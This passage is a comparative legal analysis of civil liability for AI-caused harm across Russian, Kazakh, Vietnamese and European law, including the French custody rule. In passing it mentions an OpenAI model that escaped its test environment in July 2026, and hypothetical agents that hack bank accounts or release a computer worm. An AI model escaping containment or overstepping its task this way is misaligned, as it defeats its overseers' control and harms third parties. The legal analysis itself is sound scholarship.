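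In *Новые законы в России*, a survey from Moscow's Gaidar Institute, Chernovol (2026) criticises the law for covering too little. A bank's credit-scoring system or a factory's system for spotting faulty goods may be too small and specialised to fall under it, although errors in either can hurt people. Chernovol also notes that the law places no safety duties on the firms that give users access to models, or on the users themselves.

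The definition of a developer may matter if liability rules are added later. It covers companies that modify an existing model, so a firm that fine-tunes someone else's weights could qualify. Private individuals not registered as entrepreneurs fall outside it. According to LINUX.ORG.RU's *Что изменит новый российский закон об ИИ для энтузиастов, обучающих ИИ на публичных данных* (2026), the government's bill had included individuals, but the final text dropped them. A hobbyist who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model and offers it to the public would therefore not be its developer, though other provisions apply to anyone who makes a model available. The law has no special rules for merged models or adapters, which are small trained additions that change how a model behaves.

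The drafters left liability to subordinate acts, www1.ru reported, which the government can issue without a new statute. Under Article 3 of the Civil Code, the Code prevails over a government decree that contradicts it. The government could define technical standards that courts then use to judge fault, but exempting AI from Article 1079 or abolishing joint liability under Article 1080 would require another federal law.

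Legislators left liability out deliberately. Anton Nemkin, a Duma deputy quoted in *Госдума приняла закон об искусственном интеллекте* (Kulikov and Kapranov, 2026), said they had avoided overloading the text because they did not want to lose the global technology race. In the same article, the IT specialist Roman Mezentsev complains that the industry needs to know who pays for damage when a model hallucinates: the user, the company that deployed it or the developer of the underlying model. Both positions are understandable, but the omission leaves developers exposed to a strict liability rule of uncertain scope, which may be harder to plan for than a clear one.

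In September 2026 the Prosecutor General's Office called for clearly separating the responsibilities of the developer, the organisation that deploys a system and the person who uses its output, as Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported in *В Генпрокуратуре предложили разделять ответственность разработчиков и пользователей ИИ* (2026). This proposal resembles the March draft's idea of a chain. It would be compatible with the Code if it governed only how the firms divide the cost after one of them has paid the victim. If it also limited what the victim could collect from each, Sukhanov's objection would apply again.

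At a conference in Kazan, Russian specialists also proposed compulsory insurance for owners of AI systems, according to Garant's *Эксперты предлагают ввести обязательное страхование для владельцев систем ИИ*. Vedomosti's *Совет по кодификации предложил вписать обучение нейросетей в Гражданский кодекс* (2026) reports that in November the council on civil legislation proposed its own changes, chiefly to write the training of neural networks into the Civil Code.

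### Kazakhstan: duties in one law, damages in another

Kazakhstan adopted its AI law on 17 November 2025, before Russia. The law requires those in charge of AI systems to manage risks and keep the systems under control, and it leaves compensation for damage to the Civil Code.

The Kazakh code has the same two liability rules as the Russian one. Under Article 917, a person who unlawfully causes harm must pay unless they prove that they were not at fault. Under Article 931, those whose activity involves increased danger to others must pay even if they were not at fault, unless they prove force majeure or the victim's intent. Article 931 gives transport organisations, industrial enterprises, building sites and vehicle owners as examples, but the list is open, so a Kazakh judge would face much the same choice as a Russian one.

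The duties of control could affect that choice, but they do not rule out treating AI as a source of increased danger, because people can have a duty to control something and sometimes be unable to. Traffic law, for example, requires drivers to keep control of their cars, and cars are among the standard examples of such a source. A developer might still argue that the legislature regards AI as controllable, since it ordered people to control it, and that AI therefore does not fit the usual description of a source of increased danger.

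The duties help a victim more when the case falls under Article 917, because the defendant then has to disprove fault. A firm that cannot show it managed the risks as the AI law requires will struggle to do so. A firm with good records could still escape liability for an accident that happened despite its precautions.

### Vietnam: the deployer pays first

Article 601 of Vietnam's 2015 Civil Code closely resembles the rule in former Soviet states. It makes the owner of a "source of extreme danger", or the person to whom the owner has transferred possession or use, liable without fault. Such sources include motor vehicles, power lines, working factories, weapons, explosives, poisons and wild animals. The owner or possessor has a defence if the harm was entirely the victim's intentional fault, or if it arose from force majeure or an emergency.

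Unlike the Russian list, the Vietnamese list ends with other sources of extreme danger "as provided by law". A Vietnamese judge who thinks that an AI system resembles an explosive therefore has less freedom to add it, because another legal provision has to do so.

Vietnam's Law No. 134/2025/QH15 on artificial intelligence, in force since March 2026, sets its own liability rule for high-risk systems. If such a system causes damage even though it was managed and used properly, the deployer must compensate the victim, subject to defences that follow Article 601. Victims can therefore get much the same protection for high-risk systems as under the older rule, without having to persuade a court that software belongs in the same legal category as explosives and wild animals.

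The deployer can pass the cost back to the provider or developer if their contract allows it. Suppose a small clinic in Hanoi uses a high-risk diagnostic product built on a frontier model, and the product injures a patient through no fault of the clinic. The clinic must compensate the patient, and it may have had no power to negotiate the terms that determine whether it can recover the money. A large developer could therefore leave the cost with its customers. If the developer offered the diagnostic service itself, it would be the deployer and would have to compensate the patient.

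This differs sharply from the CIS model law, under which the same patient could sue the developer directly. It answers the objection that developers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, since the clinic knows what it is using the product for. But the clinic cannot retrain the model, and the developer, which could make it safer, bears the cost of harm only through contracts, lost sales or a claim that it broke the law.

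The lawyer Ilya Vasilchuk, whose account of the Vietnamese law appears in Lvova's *Юрист рассказал об ответственности за причиненный ИИ вред* (2026), says third parties who interfere with an algorithm may be liable. A hacker who takes over a system would be one example. Unlike the theft defence in Article 1079, a rule about interference does not depend on whether the holder lost possession, but it gives a victim little help if nobody can find the hacker.

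The five texts compare as follows:

| Text | Who pays the victim | Is fault needed? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIS model law, 2025 | Owner, developer and operator, jointly | No, for high-risk AI | None unless a national parliament adopts it |
| Russian draft, March 2026 | Developer, operator, service owner or user, in proportion to fault | Yes | Never enacted |
| Russian Law No. 243-FZ, July 2026 | Left to the Civil Code | No, if the AI is a source of increased danger; otherwise the defendant must disprove fault | In force in part; more provisions from March 2027 |
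| Kazakh AI law, 2025 | Left to the Civil Code | As in Russia | In force |
| Vietnamese AI law, 2025 | Deployer of a high-risk system, with a possible contractual claim against the developer | No, for high-risk AI | In force since March 2026 |

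## Continental Europe: general clauses, listed hazards and operator liability

Russian courts may add AI to the list of hazards in Article 1079 because the list is open-ended, whereas Vietnamese courts must wait until another law names AI. Continental European systems differ in much the same way. Italy has a general clause on dangerous activities, enacted in 1942, which courts can apply to technologies its drafters did not foresee. Germany has separate statutes for separate hazards, and strict liability does not cover a hazard that no statute names. French law uses neither approach and makes a thing's custodian liable whether or not the thing is dangerous.

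### Italy's clause on dangerous activities

Article 2050 of the Italian Civil Code covers activities that are dangerous by their nature or because of the means used. Anyone who harms another person while carrying on such an activity must compensate them unless they prove that they took all suitable measures to avoid the harm. Suppose a swimming pool operator lets an AI agent control the chlorine, and an overdose injures a swimmer's lungs. The swimmer has to prove the injury and its cause, and persuade the court that running a pool this way is dangerous. She does not have to find the error in the software or show that the operator was careless.

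The words about means matter most for AI, since they allow a court to treat an ordinary activity as dangerous because of the tool used. Oertel (2024), in *Strict Liability in the Principles of European Tort Law*, reports that courts consider the severity and probability of the threatened harm. They have applied the article to hunting with firearms but leave railways under ordinary fault liability. In 1980 the Court of Cassation required proof that a tram driver was at fault for a collision. A developer could not easily predict from these results how a court would classify a language model.

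The defence puts Article 2050 between fault and strict liability. In an ordinary Russian tort case the defendant also has to disprove fault, but reasonable care is enough. An Italian defendant has to prove that it took every suitable measure, and courts rarely accept that it did unless an outside event caused the harm. Care still matters in principle, whereas a Russian crane operator gains nothing by showing that it inspected the cable. Oertel counts the article as a general clause on strict liability, and so does the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report for the European Commission, although the article's wording describes a presumption of fault. Steininger (2023) observes that lawyers largely agree on the core meaning of "fault" but find "strict liability" harder to define, and Article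 2050 illustrates the difficulty.

For a frontier model, the outcome would depend on how strictly a court read the word "all". Developers know that testing misses some harmful behaviour and that safeguards sometimes fail. A strict court could hold the pool liable for not having a person approve each dose. A more lenient court might accept careful testing and monitoring as enough, and the swimmer would then gain little more than a reversed burden of proof.

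Italy's rule on dangerous activities is less closely tied to physical hazards than Russia's. Until 2018, Italy's data protection code applied Article 2050 to damage caused by processing personal data. This shows that the article can cover harm done with information, although the legislature made that extension and a court might not do the same for AI. Courts have also applied the article to manufacturers whose products remain dangerous after sale, including the maker of a drug contaminated with hepatitis. On that reasoning, an injured swimmer might be able to hold the model's developer liable as well as the pool's operator.

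As of April 2025, Italy had no civil liability rule specific to AI, according to the Association Henri Capitant (2025). Bonamini's *Criteri di rischio e regole di responsabilità nell’utilizzo dell’intelligenza artificiale* considers existing grounds of liability, from product liability to Article 2050, and uses risk to decide how strong the victim's remedy should be.

### The Baltic clauses

Some EU member states have rules much closer to Russia's. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies lists Estonia's clause on a "major source of danger" and Latvia's on activities that carry increased risk for others. Article 6.270 of Lithuania's Civil Code is similar and gives examples such as vehicles, explosives and construction.

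Estonia's version, Section 1056 of the Law of Obligations Act, is the most useful for AI because it defines the danger. A thing or activity qualifies if it may cause major or frequent damage even when a specialist handles it with due care. The person who manages it is then liable without fault. This wording avoids the Russian dispute over whether the source of danger is an activity or an object. It also weakens the argument that a model is not dangerous because nearly all requests to it end harmlessly, since rare damage is enough if it is major.

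A frontier developer would struggle to deny that harm can happen despite expert care, because its own specialists cannot make the safeguards fully reliable. It could still dispute whether the possible damage is major and who manages a downloaded copy. The Estonian rule ordinarily covers death, injury and damage to things, so someone who lost only money to a fraudulent AI agent would need another basis for a claim.

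### Germany's list and Poland's natural forces

German legislators have imposed strict liability hazard by hazard. Oertel describes statutes for motor vehicles, railways, aircraft, power lines, pipelines and nuclear plants, and an environmental law that lists about 100 types of installation. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies found that Austria was the only member state whose courts could extend such specific rules by analogy. A German judge who thinks a frontier model is as dangerous as a listed chemical plant therefore cannot extend strict liability to it and has to leave that to parliament.

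Strict liability still applies when AI operates something on the list. If a model drives a car into a cyclist, the car's keeper is strictly liable under the Road Traffic Act, as the keeper would be if a human were driving. Other rules govern the liability of the model's developer. If the same model tells a worker to mix two chemicals that give off a poisonous gas, no strict liability statute covers the advice itself. The worker would have to rely on fault-based liability, product liability or workplace insurance.

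A list of hazards gives firms and their insurers certainty, but equally dangerous activities can fall under different rules for years. Oertel proposes combining a general clause with a list of standard examples, because courts lack the time and money to research every new hazard and a list alone cannot keep up with technology. The judge would weigh factors including the likelihood and size of the harm, who benefits, whether the risk is insurable, and whether the victim exposed the defendant to a similar risk in return.

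Oertel leaves AI for further research, but some of these factors clearly favour strict liability for a hosted frontier model. The developer exposes strangers to a risk that they do not impose on it in return, it earns money from the model, and fault is hard to prove. Insurability may weigh against strict liability, since insurers have little claims history to work from.

Poland has a broader rule than Germany, but it identifies dangerous undertakings by their energy source. Article 435 of the Polish Civil Code makes the operator of an undertaking driven by natural forces, such as steam, gas, electricity or liquid fuels, strictly liable for harm that its operation causes. Oertel notes that the article covers railways. On a literal reading, a frontier developer might also qualify, because data centres and the models they run need electricity.

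If using electricity were enough to qualify under Article 435, every office with computers would qualify too. Polish courts avoid such results by asking whether natural forces drive the enterprise as a whole or only power some of its equipment. A data centre comes closer to qualifying than an office does, because its whole business is turning electricity into computation. But even if a court accepted that argument, electricity use is a poor measure of the harm software can do. A developer with its own data centre might be strictly liable while a competitor that rented servers was not, although their models were equally dangerous. Article 435 also excuses the operator when a third party for whom it is not responsible was solely at fault, which would help a developer whose model a criminal had misused.

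### A common European rule

The European Group on Tort Law, a network of scholars, tried to state a shared rule in its non-binding Principles of European Tort Law. Under Article 5:101, anyone who carries on an "abnormally dangerous activity" is liable, regardless of fault, for damage "characteristic to the risk presented by the activity and resulting from it".

Under the article, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of damage", the risk persists "even when all due care is exercised in its management", and the activity "is not a matter of common usage". Either the seriousness or the likelihood of the damage can make the risk significant. The article does not apply where another rule imposes strict liability. Article 5:102 allows national law to add further categories, including by analogy with comparable risks.

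The word "characteristic" would usefully limit strict liability for general-purpose models. If a court considered a model abnormally dangerous because it could carry out cyberattacks, the developer would be strictly liable for a cyberattack but not for a false statement about somebody's career. The exclusion of activities in common usage is harder to defend. Oertel points out that it leaves out driving and the pipelines that supply homes, for which many European countries impose strict liability. It could also exempt an AI model just as the model's popularity exposed more people to the danger.

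### Strict liability for the operator

European experts and politicians have also proposed a separate rule that would make the operator of an AI system strictly liable. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies defined the operator as the person who controls the risk and who benefits from the technology. Its members debated whether the producer should be liable instead, since producers can prevent malfunctions more cheaply than owners. They also recognised that an owner decides when and where to use a machine, and that owners would pay for the producer's insurance through higher prices anyway.

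The experts would make whichever operator has more control over the risk strictly liable. The frontend operator is the one who mainly decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it, while the backend operator continuously defines its features and provides essential support. With a driverless car, the owner chooses the journeys, and the manufacturer may update the maps and driving software.

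They did not propose this rule for all AI. Their principle was that victims of comparable dangers deserve comparable protection, and in 2019 they thought the closest comparison was with vehicles, drones and other objects of some weight and speed that move through public places. They doubted that strict liability suited even surgical robots, because contracts already protected patients. They said little that would support applying strict liability to a model that harms people through text or code.

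In October 2020, the European Parliament voted 626 to 25 to ask the Commission for a regulation on AI liability. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) contains a full draft, which covers physical and virtual activities. Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable, with force majeure as a defence, and would have had to carry insurance. An annex would have listed all high-risk systems and the critical sectors that used them, and the Commission would have reviewed the list at least every six months. Operators of other systems would have been liable unless they proved they were not at fault.

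Parliament compared the operator to a car owner, because both control a risk to others. It also expected the operator to be the first party a victim could identify. Unlike the Expert Group, it would have made all operators jointly and severally liable, and they would have divided the cost according to how much each controlled the risk.

The draft limited compensation to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or serious immaterial harm that caused economic loss. Each limit was a total shared by everyone harmed by the same operation of the same system. If one accident killed ten people and each family lost €1 million, each would receive €200,000. If a model released a computer worm that damaged a million machines, and a court treated this as one operation, the owners would receive an average of one euro per machine. For comparison, the Paris Convention on nuclear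 liability generally requires states to set an operator's limit at €700 million or more.

Parliament justified the low limits by saying that its rule concerned one person and one operation, while product liability might concern a whole defective product line. That reasoning suits a delivery robot, but a flaw in a hosted model can affect every customer on the same day. Parliament did encourage member states to set up temporary compensation funds for exceptional events that greatly exceeded the limits.

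### What became of the proposals

The Commission never proposed Parliament's regulation. In 2022 it proposed the AI Liability Directive instead, which kept national fault rules. Under the directive, courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases they would have presumed that the defendant's fault led to the AI system's output. The victim would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm, and normally that the defendant was at fault.

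In September 2024, Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* reported that the European Parliament's research service wanted a broader directive. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems* notes that the Commission later withdrew the proposed directive. The Commission had doubted that member states could agree. None of the operator proposals is in force, and someone hurt by a model in Estonia may have a very different claim from someone hurt by the same model in Germany.

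In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a July 2025 study for Parliament, Bertolini (2025) tried to revive the stricter approach. The study recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator answering to the victim. Bertolini's second choice was a fault rule limited to those systems. Bertolini considered the proposed directive so complicated, and of so little benefit to victims, that withdrawing it would be better than keeping it unchanged.

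The argument for a single defendant is that the cause of an accident can be uncertain. Bertolini imagines a man with an AI-controlled artificial arm who drives off the road and dies. He may have steered badly, the arm may have misread his nerve signals, or a technician may have serviced it poorly. Joint liability would not solve the problem, because it applies only to people who are already liable, and the technician may have had nothing to do with the crash. If the law made everyone liable anyway, each would buy insurance against accidents outside their control. Bertolini would have one operator compensate the victim and then recover the money from anyone else who contributed to the accident.

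This rule works well for the victim, provided the law identifies the operator in advance. Bertolini is less convincing in suggesting that the operator could be either the firm that puts the system on the market or the organisation that uses it, on the grounds that it would always be possible to tell which was liable for a particular operation. If the swimming pool changed its settings on the same day that the supplier updated the agent, the swimmer could face the same dispute about causes that the rule is meant to prevent.

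### Is the developer a backend operator?

The developer of a hosted model fits the definition of a backend operator well because it keeps the model running, changes its behaviour through updates and can block requests. The Expert Group observed that as a system becomes more autonomous, shaping its algorithms may matter more than switching it on. This favours treating the developer as the party with more control. But the pool's management chose to connect the agent to the chlorine supply, and the developer may not have known.

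The definition fits badly once a developer has posted a model's weights online, because the developer provides no continuous support to other people's copies. The operator of each copy is whoever runs it, so the result is as awkward as under the Russian rule on holders.

Parliament's draft has a further complication. It left a backend operator who was also the producer to product liability, but applied strict liability to a producer who was the only operator. Because the 2024 Product Liability Directive covers AI systems, a modern version of the draft would often treat the developer as a producer. The proposals would then produce these results, assuming that the system counted as high-risk:

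| How the model is supplied | 2019 expert report | 2020 Parliament draft | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model inside another firm's product | Whichever firm has more control | The other firm strictly; the developer if the model is defective | The firm marketing the product or the organisation using it |
| Developer's own service | Probably the developer | The developer strictly, if it is the only operator | The developer or the organisation using the service |
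| Downloaded weights inside another firm's product | Whichever firm or user controls that copy | The operators of that copy | The firm marketing the product or the organisation using it |

Under the 2020 draft, a developer could therefore reduce its liability by selling through other firms. A victim of the same error would need to prove a defect to recover from the developer if it had sold through another firm, but not otherwise. The developer may have the same control in both cases, so it is hard to justify the difference on that basis.

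### A list of uses and a model without a fixed use

All this matters only if the model is on the high-risk list, and general-purpose models fit such a list poorly. Parliament intended to judge a system partly by the purpose it was marketed for and the sector it was used in. According to Oertel, Parliament apparently had in mind uses such as medical treatment, automated public transport and the automated printing of buildings. A frontier model can contribute to all three, and its developer might learn of a high-risk use only after a customer had chosen it.

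A list of uses can still work when a customer builds an identifiable product. If a hospital supplier turns the model into diagnostic software, the supplier knows what it is selling and can insure it. The list works much less well for misuse and accidents in development. Nobody markets a model for extortion, and the OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment in July 2026 had no customer. Victims in these cases are also likely to have no contract to rely on.

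As a partial remedy, Parliament's resolution asked for strict liability when an unlisted system had repeatedly caused serious harm, and for any later listing to apply from the first proven incident. This would help after a pattern had emerged, but it would give developers little guidance before release, and a single catastrophe might not count as repeated harm. For unlisted systems, the draft also made the operator liable when an outsider had tampered with the system and was untraceable or had no money. But if a criminal runs a downloaded copy, the criminal is the operator, so this rule would not help the victim.

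Bertolini recognises that AI is too varied for one rule and would prefer separate rules for classes of application, such as traffic or medicine, but accepts the AI Act's high-risk categories as a practical alternative. His objection is that these categories reflect policy choices more than measured risk. He also calls for official certification, so that judges do not disagree about whether a system is high-risk. Certifying a diagnostic product would still leave open whether the model underneath it is high-risk.

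Legislators could instead list models by capability. The AI Act of 2024 has a separate category for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs in it if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Strict liability for that category would cover a frontier model before anyone chose a use for it. But the threshold measures computing effort, so legislators would still need to specify which harms the developer must pay for. Otherwise the developer could be strictly liable for harm from a bad recipe as well as from a cyberattack.

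## The French rule on things in one's custody

Under the first paragraph of Article 1242 of the Civil Code, people are liable for harm done by things in their custody, whether or not those things are dangerous. Courts apply the rule to floors as well as explosives. A French court would therefore not have to decide whether an AI model is dangerous enough for strict liability, but it would have to decide whether the model is a thing, and who has custody of it when one company trains it and another uses it.

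### From one sentence to a general rule

The sentence dates from 1804, but for most of the nineteenth century lawyers did not treat it as a separate basis for liability, so someone hurt by a machine had to prove fault. Delebecque explains in *La responsabilité du fait des choses* that injured workers in particular struggled to show what their employer had done wrong.

The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, changed the law in 1896 in the *Teffaine* case. A boiler on a steam tug had exploded and killed a mechanic. The court held the tug's owner liable for the boiler, even if the owner could show that the builder was at fault or that the flaw was hidden. Two years later, a separate law on workplace accidents removed such cases from the rule, which continued to apply to other cases.

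In *Jand'heur* (1930), a lorry had injured a girl. The court held that the custodian must pay unless an outside event, such as force majeure, caused the harm. The custodian cannot escape liability by proving a lack of fault or an unknown cause. This would matter a good deal for AI, because a company could not defend itself by showing that nobody can explain why its model acted as it did.

French courts still define custody as the use, direction and control of a thing. The test comes from *Franck* (1941), in which a thief took a doctor's car and killed a postman with it. The doctor was not liable because he had lost those three powers over the car.

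Legislation has since removed two large groups of cases from the custody rule. A 1985 law covers road accidents, including those involving driverless cars, and requires victims to show only that the vehicle was involved. A 1998 law covers defective products and has greatly reduced the use of the custody rule against manufacturers.

### What the victim has to prove

The courts rejected lawyers' proposals to limit the rule to dangerous things or to things that move without a person operating them. A thing can be movable or fixed. Delebecque mentions a 2007 decision that treated the floor of a flat as a thing under the rule.

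The thing must also have played an active role in the harm. Courts presume this when a moving object strikes someone. If the object was inert or never touched the victim, the victim generally has to show that it was abnormal, for example in its position or condition. In 2012 the Cour de cassation rejected a claim by a man who tripped over a concrete kerb in a shop's car park, because the kerb was in good repair, painted white and easy to see. A glass panel that shatters when someone walks into it counts as abnormal, because sound glass would have held.

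The custodian of an abnormal thing can be liable even if the thing did not start the accident. In a case decided in 2023, a seven-year-old fell from the fifth floor of a stairwell and hit his head on a bare metal rod at the bottom of the banister, where an ornamental ball was missing. The building's co-owners were liable, although the missing ball had nothing to do with the fall. By the same reasoning, an AI system that made an existing injury worse could have played an active role in it.

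The custodian avoids liability entirely by proving force majeure, which in France must be both unforeseeable and irresistible. If the victim's own fault contributed to the harm, the custodian pays less. Since 2010, the custodian has not been able to use the victim's knowledge and acceptance of the risk as a defence.

Courts interpret force majeure narrowly. In a 2016 case against the French railways, a passenger was hurt trying to get back on a train that was already moving off with its doors closed. The railway could not claim that this was unforeseeable, because passengers did it regularly, or that it was irresistible, because platform staff or different doors might have prevented it. But in 2018 the same court accepted force majeure when third parties had attacked passengers. Attempts to trick a model into helping with a crime look more like the 2016 case. Developers see them constantly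 and build safeguards against them, so they would find it hard to argue that such an attempt was unforeseeable.

Article 1242 protects people who have no contract with the defendant. Someone who has a contract normally has to sue under it, so different rules would apply to a chatbot's paying customer and to someone harmed by the chatbot who had never used it.

### Who has custody of a model

Custody depends on actual power over the thing, and an owner who lets someone else use it often keeps that power. A firm that hires out a vehicle with a driver remains the vehicle's custodian. In 2020 the Cour de cassation held that an eleven-year-old who had fired a gun without its owners' knowledge had not acquired direction and control of it. The owners, who could have locked the gun away, were still its custodians.

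A hosted model resembles a vehicle hired out with a driver, so the developer would be its custodian, much as it is the natural holder under Russia's Article 1079. Whoever runs a downloaded copy would have custody of that copy, and the developer would not be liable as its custodian, as in Russia.

French law normally recognises one custodian at a time. The courts have made exceptions for people who hold the same power together, such as a group of minors whose discarded cigarettes started a fire. A developer and a deployer hold different powers over a model, so this exception does not fit them well. An older doctrine fits them better because it divides custody by the kind of power each person has.

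### Structure and behaviour

On 5 January 1956 the Cour de cassation ruled on an oxygen cylinder that had exploded during delivery. The carrier held the cylinder and decided how to move it, so under the *Franck* definition it appeared to be its custodian. The court told the lower court to also consider whether the holder could supervise and control all the cylinder's elements. A carrier can drive carefully and stack its load properly, but it cannot check the inside of a sealed container under pressure.

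French lawyers describe the result as two kinds of custody. The carrier has custody of behaviour, which makes it responsible for how the thing is handled and used. The supplier keeps custody of structure, which makes it responsible for the thing's internal make-up even after the thing has left the supplier's premises. Berthold Goldman had proposed this division in a thesis ten years earlier.

Courts have used it sparingly, mainly for things with a "dynamism of their own" that can turn dangerous without anyone mishandling them. Delebecque cites cases in which courts applied it to a bottle of fizzy water in 1975 and refused to apply it to cigarettes in 2003. Dynamism would explain the difference, since a bottle under pressure can burst on a shelf, whereas a cigarette harms nobody until someone lights it.

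There is a good case for treating a general-purpose model like the bottle. For example, an agent might hack into bank accounts when its user innocently tells it to make money. The user can neither find this tendency nor remove it from a hosted model, whereas the developer chose the training. If the carrier was not responsible for the inside of the cylinder, it is hard to see why a small firm that rents access to a model should be responsible for the inside of the model.

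The split would also assign liability sensibly for different mistakes. Suppose an AI system that controls a farm's irrigation floods a neighbour's field. If the farmer entered the wrong boundaries, the fault lay in how he used the system, and he should pay as custodian of its behaviour. If the system misread accurate data from the moisture sensors, the cause was its structure, and the developer should pay.

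Custody of structure is most attractive for open weights because, unlike liability under the Russian rule on holders, it does not depend on possession. The oxygen supplier, for example, no longer had the cylinder. A developer could therefore remain liable for a dangerous tendency it built into the weights, even if it did not know who was running them.

### Where the division breaks down

The oxygen supplier sealed its cylinders, but a developer that publishes a model's weights expects people to change them. Someone who trains away the model's safeguards has altered its structure, and it would be odd to leave the original developer solely responsible for the result. A court might treat that person as the custodian of the altered part. It would then have to decide whether the harm came from the missing safeguard or from the ability the safeguard had blocked, and it could plausibly decide either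 way.

When a model is hosted, custody of its structure is hard to separate from custody of its behaviour. The developer controls the model's structure and also has power over its behaviour through updates, filters and monitoring. The deployer writes standing instructions and decides which tools the model may use, so it too has some of both kinds of custody. For most hosted models, a court could more simply hold the developer liable as the ordinary custodian, without dividing custody.

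The flooded neighbour may not know whether the farmer's settings or the model's reading of the sensors caused the flood, and the two defendants can blame each other. Leduc (2025), in *L’I.A et la responsabilité civile*, the French report for an international conference on AI, discusses a similar case, in which an elderly person has two defective home-help robots and cannot tell which one injured her. Courts can presume causation against both manufacturers, because both are strictly liable, and order each to pay in full. A court might treat the two custodians of one model in the same way, although the defect is already established in Leduc's example and the neighbour would have no comparable fact to rely on.

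Lawyers who discuss the split for AI disagree about what it divides. *Vers une responsabilité civile « présumée » ?* (Métais, 2024), a short note for the Club des juristes, a French legal think tank, describes a proposal that gives the hardware manufacturer custody of the physical structure and the software developer custody of the behaviour, meaning the algorithm. In this version, the user has custody of neither, and the developer has custody of the behaviour instead of the structure. The proposal works for a robot with a separate body and program. As Métais points out, it does not cover AI without a physical shell, which includes most uses of a frontier model.

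### Is a model a thing?

Leduc reports that French law classes AI systems as things rather than persons, but this does not settle whether they count as things under Article 1242. Robots certainly do, but Leduc finds serious doubt about whether "disembodied" systems, such as a chatbot or a bank's lending software, do.

Some scholars would include intangible things because the courts have rejected every earlier attempt to narrow the category. Others reply that the rule's other elements require a physical object, which can be in the wrong place or in bad repair and which a person can take hold of or hand over. A model, by contrast, can exist in thousands of identical copies, and a person can use one from another continent.

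The reform drafts, a Justice Ministry draft of 2017 and a Senate proposal of 2020, favour the narrower view. Their drafters chose to leave software out by expressly limiting the rule to tangible things. Neither text has become law, and *Rupture de l’élastique de la nacelle d’un manège forain* (Kahn, 2026) still discusses them as proposals.

A victim could try to avoid the problem by basing the claim on the server that runs the model, since a server is tangible. That would probably fail if the server worked as intended. In the irrigation case the neighbour has a better option, because pumps and water are physical things in the farmer's custody. But that would make only the farmer liable, not the company that trained the model.

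Leduc expects disembodied systems to cause mostly purely financial loss and moral harm. For example, ChatGPT described an Australian local politician as convicted of corruption when he had exposed it. French tort law compensates such losses in principle, but the rules on defective products do not. Strict liability for things could fill this gap, but it is least certain to apply to disembodied systems because of the doubt about whether it covers intangible things.

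An insurance company sued Google because its search engine suggested the word "escroc" (crook) after the company's name. In 2013, the Cour de cassation found for Google, reasoning that the suggestions came from an automatic process with random results and so did not express any intention on Google's part. The claim concerned the special law on defamation and insult. But under the custody rule as stated in *Jand'heur*, Google's lack of intention would not have been a defence if the software was a thing and had behaved abnormally.

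### Abnormal behaviour in a system that always makes some errors

Software does not touch the victim, so a court would probably require proof that it was abnormal, as it does for other things that cause harm without contact. Both Métais and Leduc treat this requirement as a major obstacle. Models produce results by statistical inference, and even a well-made one is sometimes wrong. If occasional error is normal, one harmful error does not prove that the model was abnormal.

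If a diagnostic system misses a treatable tumour, the patient might show that a competent radiologist would have found it, but the same system may find tumours that radiologists miss. She might instead compare error rates, but she would need to know the system's rate and have a standard to judge it by, which could be the maker's claims, human performance or a similar system. Leduc describes these difficulties for product defects, and they apply equally to the custody rule because both kinds of claim depend on some departure from the normal. The patient could also look for a specific flaw in the training, but even the system's designers may be unable to trace how it reached its answer.

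This objection is strongest for systems that give uncertain predictions. Some failures are so blatant that a court could infer abnormality from the event itself. Leduc accepts this for an irrigation system that misreads good data and floods several fields. The Cour de cassation reasoned similarly in the February 2026 decision that Kahn analyses. An elastic cord had broken on a fairground ride that threw its passengers almost 40 metres into the air. An expert listed several possible causes, including heat where the operator stored the cord, but the court still found the cord defective because nobody could seriously dispute that it should not snap during a ride. This reasoning fits an agent that empties a stranger's bank account while doing its user's bookkeeping better than it fits the missed tumour.

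If existing law proves inadequate, Leduc suggests abandoning the requirement of abnormality for AI and limiting compensation in return. He cites a proposal by Samir Mérabet that would make someone strictly liable even when an AI system had worked normally, but only for physical and psychological injury. This would help the patient with the missed tumour, but not the politician whose reputation was damaged or the person whose bank account was emptied, whom the existing rules protect least.

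### When the custodian is also the producer

Even if a court accepted that a model was a thing, that it had behaved abnormally and that the developer had custody of its structure, the developer could still argue that victims cannot sue producers under the general rule on things. Leduc reports that French courts take this position, and cites a Cour de cassation decision of 26 October 2022. The reason is an EU rule that prevents member states from running a parallel strict regime for defective products. A victim cannot avoid the product rules by pleading the case differently. According to UNJF, a French online law school, the Cour de cassation held in 2017, in a farmer's claim against Monsanto, that judges must apply those rules on their own initiative where the facts call for them.

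This removes most of the practical value of custody of structure, which in 1956 gave victims a way to hold a maker liable for a danger inside the thing it made. A person who sues a developer today over a flaw in a marketed model is making the same complaint, but French law now treats it as a product liability claim, which requires proof of a defect.

A victim can still sue a producer for fault if the fault is distinct from the product's defect. In November 2023, the Cour de cassation gave as examples keeping a product in circulation while knowing of its defect and failing to stay vigilant about its risks. A developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in its hosted model and left the model running might be liable on this basis, but this is fault liability, so the claim requires evidence of what the developer knew.

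It is less clear whether the bar also covers losses that product liability does not compensate, and the reason for the bar is weaker for those losses. Leduc notes that the EU's Court of Justice allowed national laws to cover damage to business property, although the directive covers only property for private use. By similar reasoning, France might be free to apply Article 1242 to purely financial losses. However, Leduc states the bar on suing producers without such an exception and cites no decision that allows one.

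The custody rule may be most useful against a developer that has not sold anything. Producers can defend a product liability claim by showing that they never put the product into circulation. The OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in July 2026 had no customers, and its developer had the use, direction and control of it. If such a model damaged a stranger's computers in France, the ban on suing producers as custodians should not apply, because nobody had marketed a product. The developer might argue that it had lost control, but neither *Franck* nor Russia's theft defence would help, because no thief had taken the model. A court would still have to accept that a model counts as a thing under the rule.

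### Deployers, and who bears the cost in the end

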